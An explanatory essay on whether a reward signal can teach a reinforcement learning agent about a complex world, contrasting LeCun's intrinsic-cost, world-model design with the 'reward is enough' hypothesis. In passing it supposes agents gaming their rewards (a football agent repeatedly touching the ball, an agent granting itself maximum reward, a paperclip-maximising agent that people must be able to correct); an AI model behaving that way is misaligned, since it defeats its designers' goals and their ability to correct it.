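# Whether reward can tell an agent what to learn about a complex world, and the problem of intrinsic cost functions

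## What a reward is, and three things it is asked to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Researchers disagree about how much an agent can learn about a complex world from this single number. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2022 that rewards carry too little information for an agent to learn about such a world. Defenders of the "reward is enough" hypothesis hold that pursuing reward can produce every ability we associate with intelligence.

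### The loop of observation, action and reward

*ALOE* (2026), a paper on robot training, describes a household robot that folds laundry. It has two arms, a camera on each wrist, a third camera on its head, and sensors in its body that give 32 readings. At each step the robot receives the camera images and sensor readings as observations and chooses an action, which is a list of 14 numbers that controls the arms. It then receives a reward, and the loop starts again. An episode is one run through the task, from the crumpled shirt in the basket to either a folded shirt or a failure.

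The engineers wrote the reward by hand. The robot gets −1 for each step until the clothes are neatly folded, and then 0. It gets a fixed penalty if it closes its gripper on nothing, picks up several layers at once, keeps shaking the garment, folds before flattening, flattens again halfway through, hits the table or runs out of time. The robot therefore does best by folding quickly and cleanly.

The state is the condition of the world at a given moment, or at least everything in it that affects what happens next, such as how a sleeve lies underneath the shirt. The cameras show only part of the state. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It assigns a probability to each possible action, given the state or whatever the agent has observed of it.

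An agent that cared only about its next reward would never spread out a shirt in order to fold it later. What it maximises is therefore the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, defines it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so at ten steps a second, a discount factor of 0.95 gives it a two-second horizon. If a fold takes a minute, a reward at the end of it would count for almost nothing.

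Chance also plays a part, both in how the cloth falls and in what the policy picks. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts there and follows its policy $\pi$:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over all possible outcomes under that policy, and the part after the bar fixes the starting state as $s$. The whole expression is the expected discounted return, which most reinforcement learning methods are designed to increase. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, says that reward measures immediate performance and value measures performance in the long run. The laundry robot gets the same −1 for spreading the shirt as for dropping it in a heap, but the spread shirt has the higher value because fewer steps remain.

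### How the number changes the agent

Suppose the policy is a neural network, and write $\theta$ (theta) for all its adjustable parameters. A policy gradient method lets the robot try the task, then shifts $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[R(\tau)\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\right]$$

$J(\theta)$ is the expected return of the policy with parameters $\theta$. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ most quickly raises the quantity written after it. The letter $\tau$ stands for one episode, $R(\tau)$ for its discounted return, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ for the average over the episodes that the policy produces. Inside the sum, $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the policy gave, in state $s_k$, to the action $a_k$ it took at step $k$. Each term of the sum points towards parameters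 that would make that action more likely. Unlikely actions turn up less often, and the logarithm corrects for this by giving them a larger push when they do.

The return multiplies the whole sum, so the same number scales the update for every action in the episode, good or bad. The good actions gain an advantage only over many episodes. This is the credit assignment problem. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with a student who studies for weeks, eats a bowl of cereal the night before the test and gets a top mark. The student has to work out that the mark came from the studying and not the cereal.

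The formula also contains no derivative of the reward itself. The robot learns how much reward its actions earned, but it can't calculate which small change of grip would have earned more, so it has to try one and see. LeCun means this when he calls the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning an unknown function.

On its own, the method is very noisy. Under the *ALOE* reward every return is negative, so each episode lowers the probability of everything the robot did, though by less when it folded fast. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the return the agent could have expected anyway. The difference is positive when things went better than expected and negative when they went worse. Because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average direction of the update unchanged.

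A critic supplies that estimate. It is a second trained part of the agent, and it predicts the return from each state and corrects itself at every step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The new state is $s'$, and $\eta$ (eta) is a small number that sets the speed of learning. For example, a critic might value a crumpled shirt at −100, with no discounting. The robot tugs a corner and receives −1, and the shirt comes out flatter than usual, in a state the critic values at −90. The estimate for the crumpled shirt should then have been closer to −91, so the critic raises it slightly. The tug also gets credit immediately, long before the episode ends. A critic can therefore turn an occasional reward into a steady stream of corrections, though in this basic form its estimates still come entirely from rewards the agent has received.

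### Learning with and without a world model

All of the above is model-free, meaning that the agent learns what to do, or how good its situation is, but doesn't learn to predict what will happen next. A model-based agent also trains a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent uses this model either to search ahead before acting or to practise on simulated episodes.

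Abel describes a small grid of eleven squares in which one square gives +1, another gives −1 and the rest give nothing. A model-free agent can learn a score for each move in each square, which is enough to reach the goal, while a model-based agent learns something closer to a map. The map is still useful if someone moves the goal, but most of the scores become wrong.

Model-free learning tends to need a lot of experience. Murphy cites Atari-playing programs that take millions of frames, many days of play, to reach a level that people reach in minutes, and a robot hand that needed 100 years of simulated practice to handle a Rubik's cube. In *ReCal-VLA* (2026), a two-armed robot learned to fold a T-shirt from a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of each episode, practising partly on real shirts and partly inside a world model. After 44 real episodes, it succeeded in 84 per cent of 50 tests.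 Training only on the real robot reached 66 per cent with about as many real episodes. The researchers ran each method only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Abel notes that a world model's small errors in predicting one step can grow exponentially when the agent chains many predictions together.

A world model can learn without any reward. It can learn from the robot's recordings by predicting the next camera image from the current one and the action, then comparing its prediction with the actual image. This is called self-supervised learning because one part of the data serves as the answer for another, so nobody has to label or score anything. Language models learn to predict text in the same way. Murphy points out that an agent that plans each time it makes a decision can train its model on such reward-free data and then use it for any reward, but its decisions are much slower.

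### Bits and entropy

To compare what an agent gets from a reward with what it gets from a camera, one needs a unit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Now bend the coin so that it lands heads 99 times in 100. Hearing "heads" is hardly news, while hearing "tails" is. Information theory assigns an outcome of probability $p$ a content of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which makes heads worth about 0.014 bits and tails about 6.6. The average over both outcomes is the entropy of the coin:

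$$H = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

The fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the bent one only 0.08.

A pass-or-fail reward is like this kind of coin, with the robot's pass rate, the probability that an attempt succeeds, as the probability of heads. A robot that folds one shirt in a hundred gets 0.08 bits per episode on average, however long the episode lasts. At a pass rate of 84 per cent it gets 0.63 bits, and a robot that always fails gets none. More frequent rewards do not necessarily provide more information. The −1 that the *ALOE* robot receives at each ordinary step is almost perfectly predictable, so it carries next to no information. The information comes from when the episode ends and whether it ends in a penalty.

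The same caution applies to images. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, but each frame looks much like the last, and a lot of what changes may be irrelevant to the laundry.

### Expression, information and knowledge

Arguments about reward often conflate three questions: whether a reward can specify the goal (expression), whether the agent can learn efficiently from it (information), and whether pursuing it makes the agent learn how the world works (knowledge). A reward may do well on one and badly on another.

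Expression concerns whether an agent that maximised the number perfectly would be doing what its designers wanted, regardless of how it learned to do so. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) chose reward after ruling out two alternatives. A goal built into the agent would limit it to that one goal, and a goal explained in words would require an agent that understands language. A signal for how good the current situation is avoids both problems. Whether such a signal can capture every goal is disputed, and the long list of penalties in *ALOE* suggests that even "fold the T-shirt" has to be specified in some detail.

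A reward can match the goal closely and still give an untrained robot nothing to learn from. If the reward is 1 when a shirt ends up folded and 0 otherwise, a robot that only flails its arms will never fold the shirt, so every episode will return 0. Murphy calls this the problem of sparse reward and treats it separately from the problem of a wrong reward. Engineers often avoid it by starting with demonstrations. *ALOE* begins with 150 of them, and the *ReCal-VLA* robot also learned first from people operating its arms. A reward can also be frequent but lead the agent away from the goal. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

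The last of the three is knowledge. Legg and Hutter observe that an agent must learn about the structure of its environment to collect much reward there. How much it must learn depends on the environment. *π∗0.6* (2025), which trains robots from their own experience, includes a test in which the robot folds a single orange T-shirt that always starts flat in the same position. A fixed sequence of movements could earn full reward in that test, and the robot might know almost nothing about other clothes. The same routine would not get far in another of the paper's tasks, folding diverse laundry. Knowledge can also come without a goal. A world model trained on video may predict very well how cloth falls, but nothing in it makes a folded shirt better than a crumpled one.

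So even if we proved that rewards can express any goal, we would still not know whether an agent could learn from them in a reasonable time. We also cannot determine what the agent will know when training ends by counting bits per episode.

### Intrinsic cost and intrinsic reward

A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Engineers in control theory have long preferred to speak of costs, and so does LeCun. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines an agent with an intrinsic cost, a hard-wired, untrainable function that computes the agent's immediate "discomfort", for example from damage or from breaking a built-in rule. A separate, trainable part predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. LeCun's lecture slides (2022) describe this part as equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning.

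Intrinsic reward, a much more common phrase than intrinsic cost, usually means a reward that the agent generates for itself to encourage exploration, such as a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) explains that this reward belongs to the learning algorithm, which either adds it to the reward for the task or uses it instead. A bonus for novelty fades as the agent gets used to its surroundings, whereas an intrinsic cost for damage stays the same however often the robot has hit the table.

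The word "intrinsic" can describe either why an agent acts or where its reward is located, and *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) separates the two. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the example of hunger, which arises inside the animal but is still an extrinsic motivation, because the animal eats to meet a need and not for the sake of exploring. By that usage, LeCun's cost for damage or wasted energy is internal but extrinsic. He does not keep the terms apart, and says that "intrinsic motivations" are also in the cost module.

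Legg and Hutter had already considered where reward should come from. They wrote that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that in humans this interpretation is built in, as with the pain of touching something hot. But an agent with full control over its own reward could give itself the maximum forever. They concluded that the most accurate picture would have a goal system, separate from the agent and the environment, that interprets the state of the world and issues the reward. LeCun's intrinsic cost has the same function but is part of the agent, and training cannot alter it.

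## LeCun's case that reward carries too little information

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a long position paper posted on OpenReview in June 2022, LeCun argued for building the cost into the agent instead of leaving it to the environment. He spent about a page on the argument against reward, under the heading "Reward is not enough", in response to *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues.

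### The argument step by step

Trials in the real world are slow and sometimes dangerous, so LeCun wants an agent that needs as few as possible. His example is driving too fast around a bend. A self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn to slow down, while a person who has never driven can foresee that the car would skid.

In most reinforcement learning, the environment calculates the reward and passes it to the agent without the function that produced it. The agent can learn about that function only by acting and seeing what reward follows, so it has to estimate the gradient from many trials, as the laundry robot does. A critic eases the problem because it is a neural network, and a computer can calculate its gradient directly. But the critic only approximates the rewards, and it learned them from the same trials.

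LeCun adds that a single number gives an agent little information. He concludes that an agent with nothing else to learn from will need a very large number of trials, by the standards of people and animals, even for fairly simple tasks. An adolescent, by contrast, learns to drive in about 20 hours. The comparison is loose, since the adolescent has already spent well over a decade learning how objects move. LeCun argues that most of this background knowledge comes from watching the world, with very little trial and error. He supports this with a chart of the ages at which infants acquire ideas such as gravity and the permanence of objects, but the chart doesn't show how they acquire them.

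LeCun accepts that model-based reinforcement learning could need far fewer trials. But the world model still has to be trained, and if it learns by predicting what will happen next, most of the agent's parameters learn from observations and reward plays only a minor part. This argument concerns only how the parameters are trained, so an agent could learn nearly everything it knows through prediction and still depend on reward for everything it tries to do. The argument also doesn't settle whether an agent trained only on reward would learn to predict as well.

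LeCun has two separate complaints about reward, that it comes without a gradient and that it carries little information. His own intrinsic cost also produces only one number per state, so if that were the whole problem, his design would share it. But his agent contains the function that produces the number, so it can apply that function to states it has only imagined and calculate the gradient of the cost.

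### Unknown to whom?

In the "unknown function" sentence, LeCun is describing ordinary reinforcement learning, which he contrasts with his own proposal, where the cost is a known function. "Unknown" here means unknown to the agent, so the sentence is not an admission, as some readers have thought, that nobody can write down an objective for an AI system. The engineers behind the laundry robot in *ALOE* knew their reward rule exactly because they had written it, but the robot still had to discover by trial what earned a penalty.

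Elsewhere in the paper LeCun lists four ways to determine how an agent behaves. Engineers can program the behaviour directly, write an objective and let the agent work out how to meet it, train the agent to copy an expert, or have it infer an objective from what the expert does. He considers writing an objective much simpler than programming the behaviour, and more robust when conditions change. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) divided the cost into a task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, and "guardrail" objectives for safety, which nothing can alter. He clearly thinks that people can write objectives, but this argument doesn't settle the harder question of whether they can write good ones.

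What the agent knows also depends partly on how it is designed. Engineers who write a reward as code could often give the agent that code. They usually can't give it a formula for how the world will respond to its actions, so it needs a world model to predict those responses.

### The parts of the proposed agent

LeCun's agent has six modules. Perception estimates the current state from camera images and other sensor readings. The world model predicts later states from that estimate and a proposed sequence of actions. The cost module scores the states, and the actor searches for actions with a low total cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and the configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

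LeCun's world model predicts abstract descriptions of observations instead of every pixel. Some details, such as exactly how each leaf on a tree will flutter, are unpredictable, and a model trained to predict them would fit noise. LeCun therefore trains an encoder, which turns each observation into a more abstract description, together with a predictor that works only on those descriptions. He calls this a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation, LeCun and Manyika (2026) compare it to the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature while ignoring the positions of individual molecules. The training has to stop the encoder from giving every observation the same description, since that would make prediction trivial.

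The cost of a state $s$ has a fixed part and a trainable part:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

Each $IC_i$ is one term of the intrinsic cost, such as a penalty for overloading a joint or running low on power, and each $TC_j$ is a term of the critic. The weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ set how much each term counts, and the configurator can change them to focus the agent on a particular subgoal. LeCun keeps the intrinsic terms themselves fixed so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour. He warns that the agent's basic drives might become hard to control if the configurator could adjust the weights of these terms in complicated ways.

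The critic learns from memory. It takes a past state $s_\tau$, looks up the intrinsic cost that the agent met some time $\delta$ later, and adjusts itself to shrink the error

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

This is the simplest version. The critic allows the agent to take distant consequences into account without simulating all of them.

The configurator is the least developed part of LeCun's proposed architecture. He calls it the most mysterious and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals.

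### How the agent plans

The agent can act in two ways. In what LeCun calls Mode-1, a policy maps the current state straight to an action. In Mode-2, the agent plans. The actor proposes a sequence of actions $a[0], a[1], \dots$, and the world model predicts the resulting states one at a time:

$$s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$$

The cost module scores each predicted state, and the total is

$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$$

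The actor changes the sequence to lower $F$ and tries again. Once it finds a good sequence, the agent carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the world again and makes a new plan. Control engineers call this model-predictive control, and LeCun says he took it from them.

The actor could search by trying sequences at random, but the gradient gives it a direction. Suppose it wants to know how the first action affects the cost two steps later. The chain rule of calculus gives

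$$\frac{\partial C(s[2])}{\partial a[0]} = \frac{\partial C(s[2])}{\partial s[2]}\cdot\frac{\partial s[2]}{\partial s[1]}\cdot\frac{\partial s[1]}{\partial a[0]}$$

The cost function supplies $\partial C(s[2])/\partial s[2]$, and the world model supplies the rest. Because both are differentiable functions inside the agent, a computer can calculate the whole product by working backwards from the cost to the action. When the agent acts for real, the world takes the place of the world model, and we have no differentiable formula for the world. The agent can then only try slightly different actions and compare the results.

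Planning is slow, and LeCun's agent has only one world model, so it can work on only one complex task at a time. He suggests training the Mode-1 policy to copy the actions that planning produces, so that the agent can perform a practised skill without planning. In his 2024 lecture he recommended abandoning reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control. He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan does not turn out as predicted, to correct the world model or the critic.

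### A worked example with 20 variables

Suppose a press shapes a metal sheet with 20 pistons. An action is a list of 20 numbers, where $a_i$ is the distance in millimetres that piston $i$ moves. The sheet ends up with a height $x_i$ above each piston, and it should have the height $g_i$. The cost is the sum of the squared errors:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{20}(x_i - g_i)^2$$

In the world model, the sheet goes wherever the pistons push it, so $x_i = a_i$. All the pistons start at zero. The target is 3 mm at the first piston and −1 mm at the second.

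An agent that has this formula can differentiate it. The slope for each piston is $2(a_i - g_i)$, which is −6 for the first piston and +2 for the second. The agent gets all 20 slopes from one calculation, without moving the press. If it subtracts half of each slope from the piston's setting, every piston reaches its target in one step. With most cost functions, a planner has to take many small steps.

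If the agent can't see the formula and sees only the total cost after each pressing, it has to press once with every piston at zero, and then once more for each piston with only that piston slightly raised. This method, called finite differences, takes 21 pressings to estimate one gradient. If the agent raises the first piston by 0.1 mm, that piston's share of the cost falls from 9 to 8.41, so the estimated slope is −5.9 instead of −6.

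Noise greatly increases the number of pressings needed. If each total has a random error of about 0.1, the error in each slope is about 1.4. To reduce that to 0.1, the agent would have to repeat all 21 pressings about 200 times, for a total of about 4,200. Larger movements would reduce the effect of noise but approximate the slopes less accurately. A policy gradient method instead varies all the pistons randomly at once, so the movements of the other 19 add noise to the estimate for each piston.

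The agent could do better if it knew the general form of the cost. Without noise, it could then solve for all 20 targets from the same 21 totals and would never need to estimate a slope again. A critic that fits the rewards well gives some of the same benefit.

### When the gradient misleads

Suppose the agent has the formula again, but the real sheet springs back by a fifth after each pressing. The planner moves the first piston by 3 mm and predicts a cost of zero, but the sheet ends up at a height of 2.4 mm. The planner calculated the formula's gradient correctly, but the formula doesn't account for the springback. The slow agent that measures real totals would eventually find the right setting, 3.75 mm.

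With a camera, the planner could see after one pressing that each of the 20 heights was four-fifths of what it had predicted, and it could correct the world model straight away. From the total cost alone, it could tell that something was wrong, but not what. Here LeCun's two complaints support each other, because a planner that relies on a world model also needs rich observations to keep that model accurate.

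LeCun concedes that planning with gradients may fail even when the world model is good. A car at a fork can turn left or right, but there is no useful path in between, so a planner can't move gradually from one choice to the other. He expects this to happen most in high-level decisions. The agent would then have to search another way, such as by exploring a tree of possible choices. It could still do this inside the world model, so it would still need fewer real trials, but it would lose the efficiency of gradients. He hopes that training can produce world models in which such choices become continuous, but he doesn't say how.

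Gradient planning has had trouble on smoother tasks too. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, compared gradient planning with the cross-entropy method. That method samples many plans at random, simulates them, keeps the best few and samples new ones near those. The cost function was the distance between the predicted final state and a goal state, both in the world model's abstract description. In a simulated maze, gradient descent made the predicted distance small while the real distance stayed large. The cross-entropy method showed almost no such gap.

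Agrawal and colleagues suspect that gradient descent pushes the plan into situations the model never met in training, where its errors are large and easy to exploit. They tried running the bad plans in a simulator and training the model on the results, but this did not improve gradient planning. They also tried altering the recorded states and actions in whatever direction most increased the model's prediction error, and training it to predict the right outcome anyway. With this second kind of training, gradient planning matched or beat the cross-entropy method on six simulated tasks and one set of real-world recordings, in a tenth of the time. So gradient planning can be as efficient as LeCun expected, but a model that predicts ordinary data well does not necessarily have gradients that are useful for planning.

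The benefit also varies a lot between tasks. In *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026) tested 52 trained world models of simulated bodies such as walkers, fish and dogs. They compared using gradients to improve the best plans from the cross-entropy method with using the same planning budget for more random samples. On ten models, selected because they predicted a large improvement, gradients added an average of 67.8 points on tasks where a perfect score is about 1,000. On the other 42, the average gain was 0.2 points. The largest gains came on the humanoid and the dog, whose plans have 63 and 114 variables. This fits the press example, where each extra piston requires more probing, though the researchers could not separate the effect of the number of variables from that of other features of those bodies.

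Cai and colleagues also distinguish between search error and ranking error. In a search error, the planner fails to find a plan that the model would have rated more highly. In a ranking error, the model rates a plan above one that works better in reality. Gradients can reduce only search error. To see how much ranking matters, the researchers replaced the model's choice of the best 32 plans with the 32 that were actually best, once, in the first round of the search in a separate experiment. The final plan had a lower real cost in all 12 runs. A planner in the real world could not do this, since it would have to carry out every plan to find out which were best.

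### Bits per sample

LeCun has tried to put rough numbers on his complaint about information. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, a lecture nearly three months before the position paper, compared how much a machine has to predict for each example under three kinds of training:

| Kind of training | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|
| "Pure" reinforcement learning | An occasional reward | A few bits, for some samples |
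| Supervised learning | A label or a few numbers supplied by people | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Self-supervised learning | Any part of the input from the rest, such as future video frames | Millions of bits |

He compares the three to a cake, with self-supervised learning as the sponge, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. The low end of his range for supervised learning matches a choice among 1,000 equally likely categories, which carries just under 10 bits. Before the lecture, the technology news site Synced (2019) had reported his view that the number of examples needed to train a large machine depends on how much information it has to predict.

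In the Harvard lecture he applied similar arithmetic to children. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In that time, two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, deliver about $10^{15}$ bytes, which is about 50 times the text used to train a large language model at the time of the lecture.

These figures measure how much data arrives, and much of it is as repetitive as the laundry robot's camera images. LeCun's design also discards a large part of the input, because the encoder is supposed to drop whatever the model cannot predict. The millions of bits are therefore closer to an upper limit on what the machine learns than to a measure of it. Still, the gap between a few bits and a few million is so wide that prediction could waste nearly all of its data and provide far more information than reward. The count doesn't show how many bits a particular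 task requires, and an agent that already knows a lot may need very few.

### Burfoot's rabbit

Eleven years before LeCun's paper, Daniel Burfoot made much of the same argument in a draft book, *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011). He wrote that "supervision is scarce", because robots and animals take in an enormous amount of sensory data but get very little information from rewards, labels and teachers' corrections. He observed that people are neither ecstatic nor miserable most of the time. Their reward hardly changes, so they can learn little from it, but they can keep learning from what they see and hear.

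He imagined a robot that has to fetch coffee. A reward given only on delivery would be too sparse to guide it, so a researcher might add small rewards for standing, walking and grasping the cup, and penalties for spilling. These rewards take a great deal of work to design, and they still don't teach the robot to see. Most of that work is wasted if the researcher decides the robot should mow lawns instead.

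Burfoot's best argument is a thought experiment that doesn't depend on counting bits. A rabbit called Pedro eats an unfamiliar leaf and nearly dies. He has to recognise that leaf after a single encounter, so he must already be able to notice its hooked shape, wavy edge and long veins. But every leaf had been safe to eat until that day, so a rabbit that saw only green blobs would have earned just as much reward. Reward therefore could not have taught Pedro to see leaves in detail, and Burfoot concludes that Pedro must have learned this in some other way.

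The story works only if leaf shape had never mattered before. If Pedro had spent his life choosing between sweet leaves and bitter ones, reward could have taught him to look closely. So the example supports a narrower conclusion than Burfoot draws: reward teaches an agent the distinctions that have affected its reward so far, and the agent may suddenly need others. More frequent rewards would not solve this unless they depended on those other distinctions.

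Burfoot's remedy was to have the learner predict its whole stream of data. He proposed that the brain has an "oracular" system, which learns to predict, and an "executive" system, which uses those predictions to seek reward. The executive stays simple because it can learn so little from reward. This design is close to LeCun's division between a world model and the modules that use it. However, Burfoot's executive learns from reward, while LeCun uses a fixed cost.

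### Agents that see only their reward

Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, tested how much an agent can find out about its situation from reward alone. They trained agents whose only input was a record of their recent actions and the rewards that followed, with no cameras or position sensors.

In the simplest task, the agent moves a point towards a target, and the reward rises as it gets closer. On a flat surface, the agent can work out from one reward how far away the target is but not in which direction, so the target could be anywhere on a circle. After a move and a second reward, the target must be at one of the two points where two circles cross. A third reward, after a move in a different direction, shows which point is correct. In general, an agent needs at least $D+1$ readings to locate the target in $D$ dimensions. The press needed 21 readings for 20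 pistons for the same reason.

The researchers then added dimensions and compared these agents with others that could observe their position directly:

| Dimensions | Agent that observes its position (% of best possible reward) | Agent that receives only rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 99.6 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 95.9 |
| 4 | 99.3 | 88.1 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 86.0 |
| 6 | 99.1 | 57.2 |

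Byrd and colleagues expect the error in working out the position to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Part of the drop in performance may come from memory, because the agents kept a record of the same length regardless of the number of dimensions. In separate tests, agents that received only rewards reached 95 per cent of the performance of fully informed ones at moving a point in two dimensions, 66 per cent at balancing a pole and 70 per cent at driving a simulated racing car. During training, they had help from an expert that could observe the state, and this help mattered most in the racing task. They also needed a reward that varied informatively at every step, so the researchers replaced the racing game's original sparse reward with a richer one.

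The results support LeCun's claim that a single number carries little information about a complicated state. But they concern an agent that has to navigate by its reward. Most agents use reward only in training and act on input from other sensors, such as cameras, so they don't have to work out where they are from reward.

The same paper also reports a case where it helped that reward is a single number. The researchers gave only images to agents that already knew how to balance a pole. One agent relied on a network that estimated the full state from each image, and the other on a network that estimated just the reward. Both networks had learned from 100,000 samples. The agent with the state estimates scored 189, about the same as acting at random, while the agent with the reward estimates scored 736. That much data was too little to estimate all five dimensions of the state accurately, but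 it was enough for the one-dimensional reward.

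## The case that reward is enough, and whether one number can state a goal

LeCun asks how much an agent can learn from its reward, whereas *Reward is enough*, by Silver, Singh and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2021), asks what an agent would need to be able to do to earn a lot of it. The researchers hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. If they are right, an agent doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and language.

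### A simple reward in a complicated world

"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is being less hungry. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them in wind and snow, decide where to bury them and remember the places. It may also have to bluff other squirrels that would steal them. The squirrel needs abilities like memory and bluffing because of the forest it lives in, though neither is part of the reward. In a bare room with a full bowl of nuts, the same reward would require little more than the ability to eat.

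If the difficulty comes from the environment, the choice of reward may not matter much. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and build a company. They distinguish this idea from the weaker claim that a designer can produce any one ability by rewarding it directly, such as by giving an agent a reward for each object it identifies correctly.

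Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every step before the end. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had found it very hard to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of these by trying to win, and it discovered new openings. The same method worked for chess. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself on computers, where games are quick and harmless, so LeCun's worry about slow and dangerous trials doesn't arise.

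Silver and colleagues also explain why such an agent would have to learn. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, and might have faced polar bears or lions, locusts or war. No brain could hold all the knowledge every possible life might require, so it has to learn what its own life requires. How much of the world an agent must learn about is a separate question.

The argument so far covers what a successful agent must be able to do, and it is close to true by definition. If no agent can do well in a forest without a memory, then any agent that does well there has one. Silver and colleagues also make a riskier conjecture, that a powerful reinforcement learning agent in a rich environment will in practice acquire these abilities by trial and error. They give no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial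 environments.

### Enough as an objective, or enough as a teaching signal

Silver and colleagues anticipate the objection that reward is too "impoverished" to learn from. They reply that an agent doesn't have to rely on the raw reward, because it can use a critic, train a world model on what it observes, and watch what other agents do. The squirrel might learn how branches bend by predicting what it will see next, and still use that knowledge only to get food.

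"Reward is enough" could therefore mean that an agent needs no goal other than maximising one number, or that it could learn everything from that number alone. Silver and colleagues need only the claim about goals. LeCun's estimate of a few bits per sample counts only against the claim about learning, which Silver and colleagues more or less give up when they let the agent learn by prediction. LeCun's own agent acts only to minimise a cost, which is the same as maximising a reward, so his design is compatible with their hypothesis.

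They still disagree about how to build an agent. Adding a prediction task to the training gives the agent a second thing to optimise. Silver and colleagues would call this a method of maximising reward, and their paper leaves open which methods work best. So an agent that learned nearly everything from prediction, with a little reward at the end, would also fit their hypothesis. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, and of little help to an engineer deciding how much of the training to devote to prediction and how much to reward.

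Silver and colleagues object that prediction provides no principle for choosing actions. LeCun would agree, since his agent has a cost module for that purpose. A set of lecture slides from McGill University, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggests that the world may be too complex to model in full without the focus that goals provide. This is a good reason to let reward influence what the world model learns. LeCun's encoder is meant to drop details that the model can't predict, but many predictable details are useless too, such as the pattern on the kitchen tiles. The slides also include the caveat that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not nearly rich enough to test the hypothesis.

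### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025) take the position further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, arguing that AI systems are running out of useful human data and will soon learn mostly from their own experience. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people over many years. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

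Silver and Sutton also want to change where rewards come from. Developers often train language models on ratings from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, which they call "prejudgement". An expert can read a cake recipe and guess whether the cake will be good, but a "grounded" reward would come from people who have eaten the cake. If the rewards come only from the expert, the agent can never learn that a recipe is better than the expert thinks. Silver and Sutton suggest many other measurements that could serve as rewards, including exam results, resting heart rate, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a new material.

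A single measurement would make a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines many measurements into one reward, depending on what the user wants. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The agent optimises this combination, while an outer process adjusts the network to increase the satisfaction the user reports. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback can guide a large amount of learning in this way.

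Silver and Sutton also recommend a world model that predicts the consequences of the agent's actions, including its reward. This brings them closer to LeCun than the slogans suggest. The main remaining difference is that their reward function changes with experience, while LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay fixed. They see this flexibility as a safety benefit, because people could correct a bad reward before an agent used up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. They admit that this isn't guaranteed, and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

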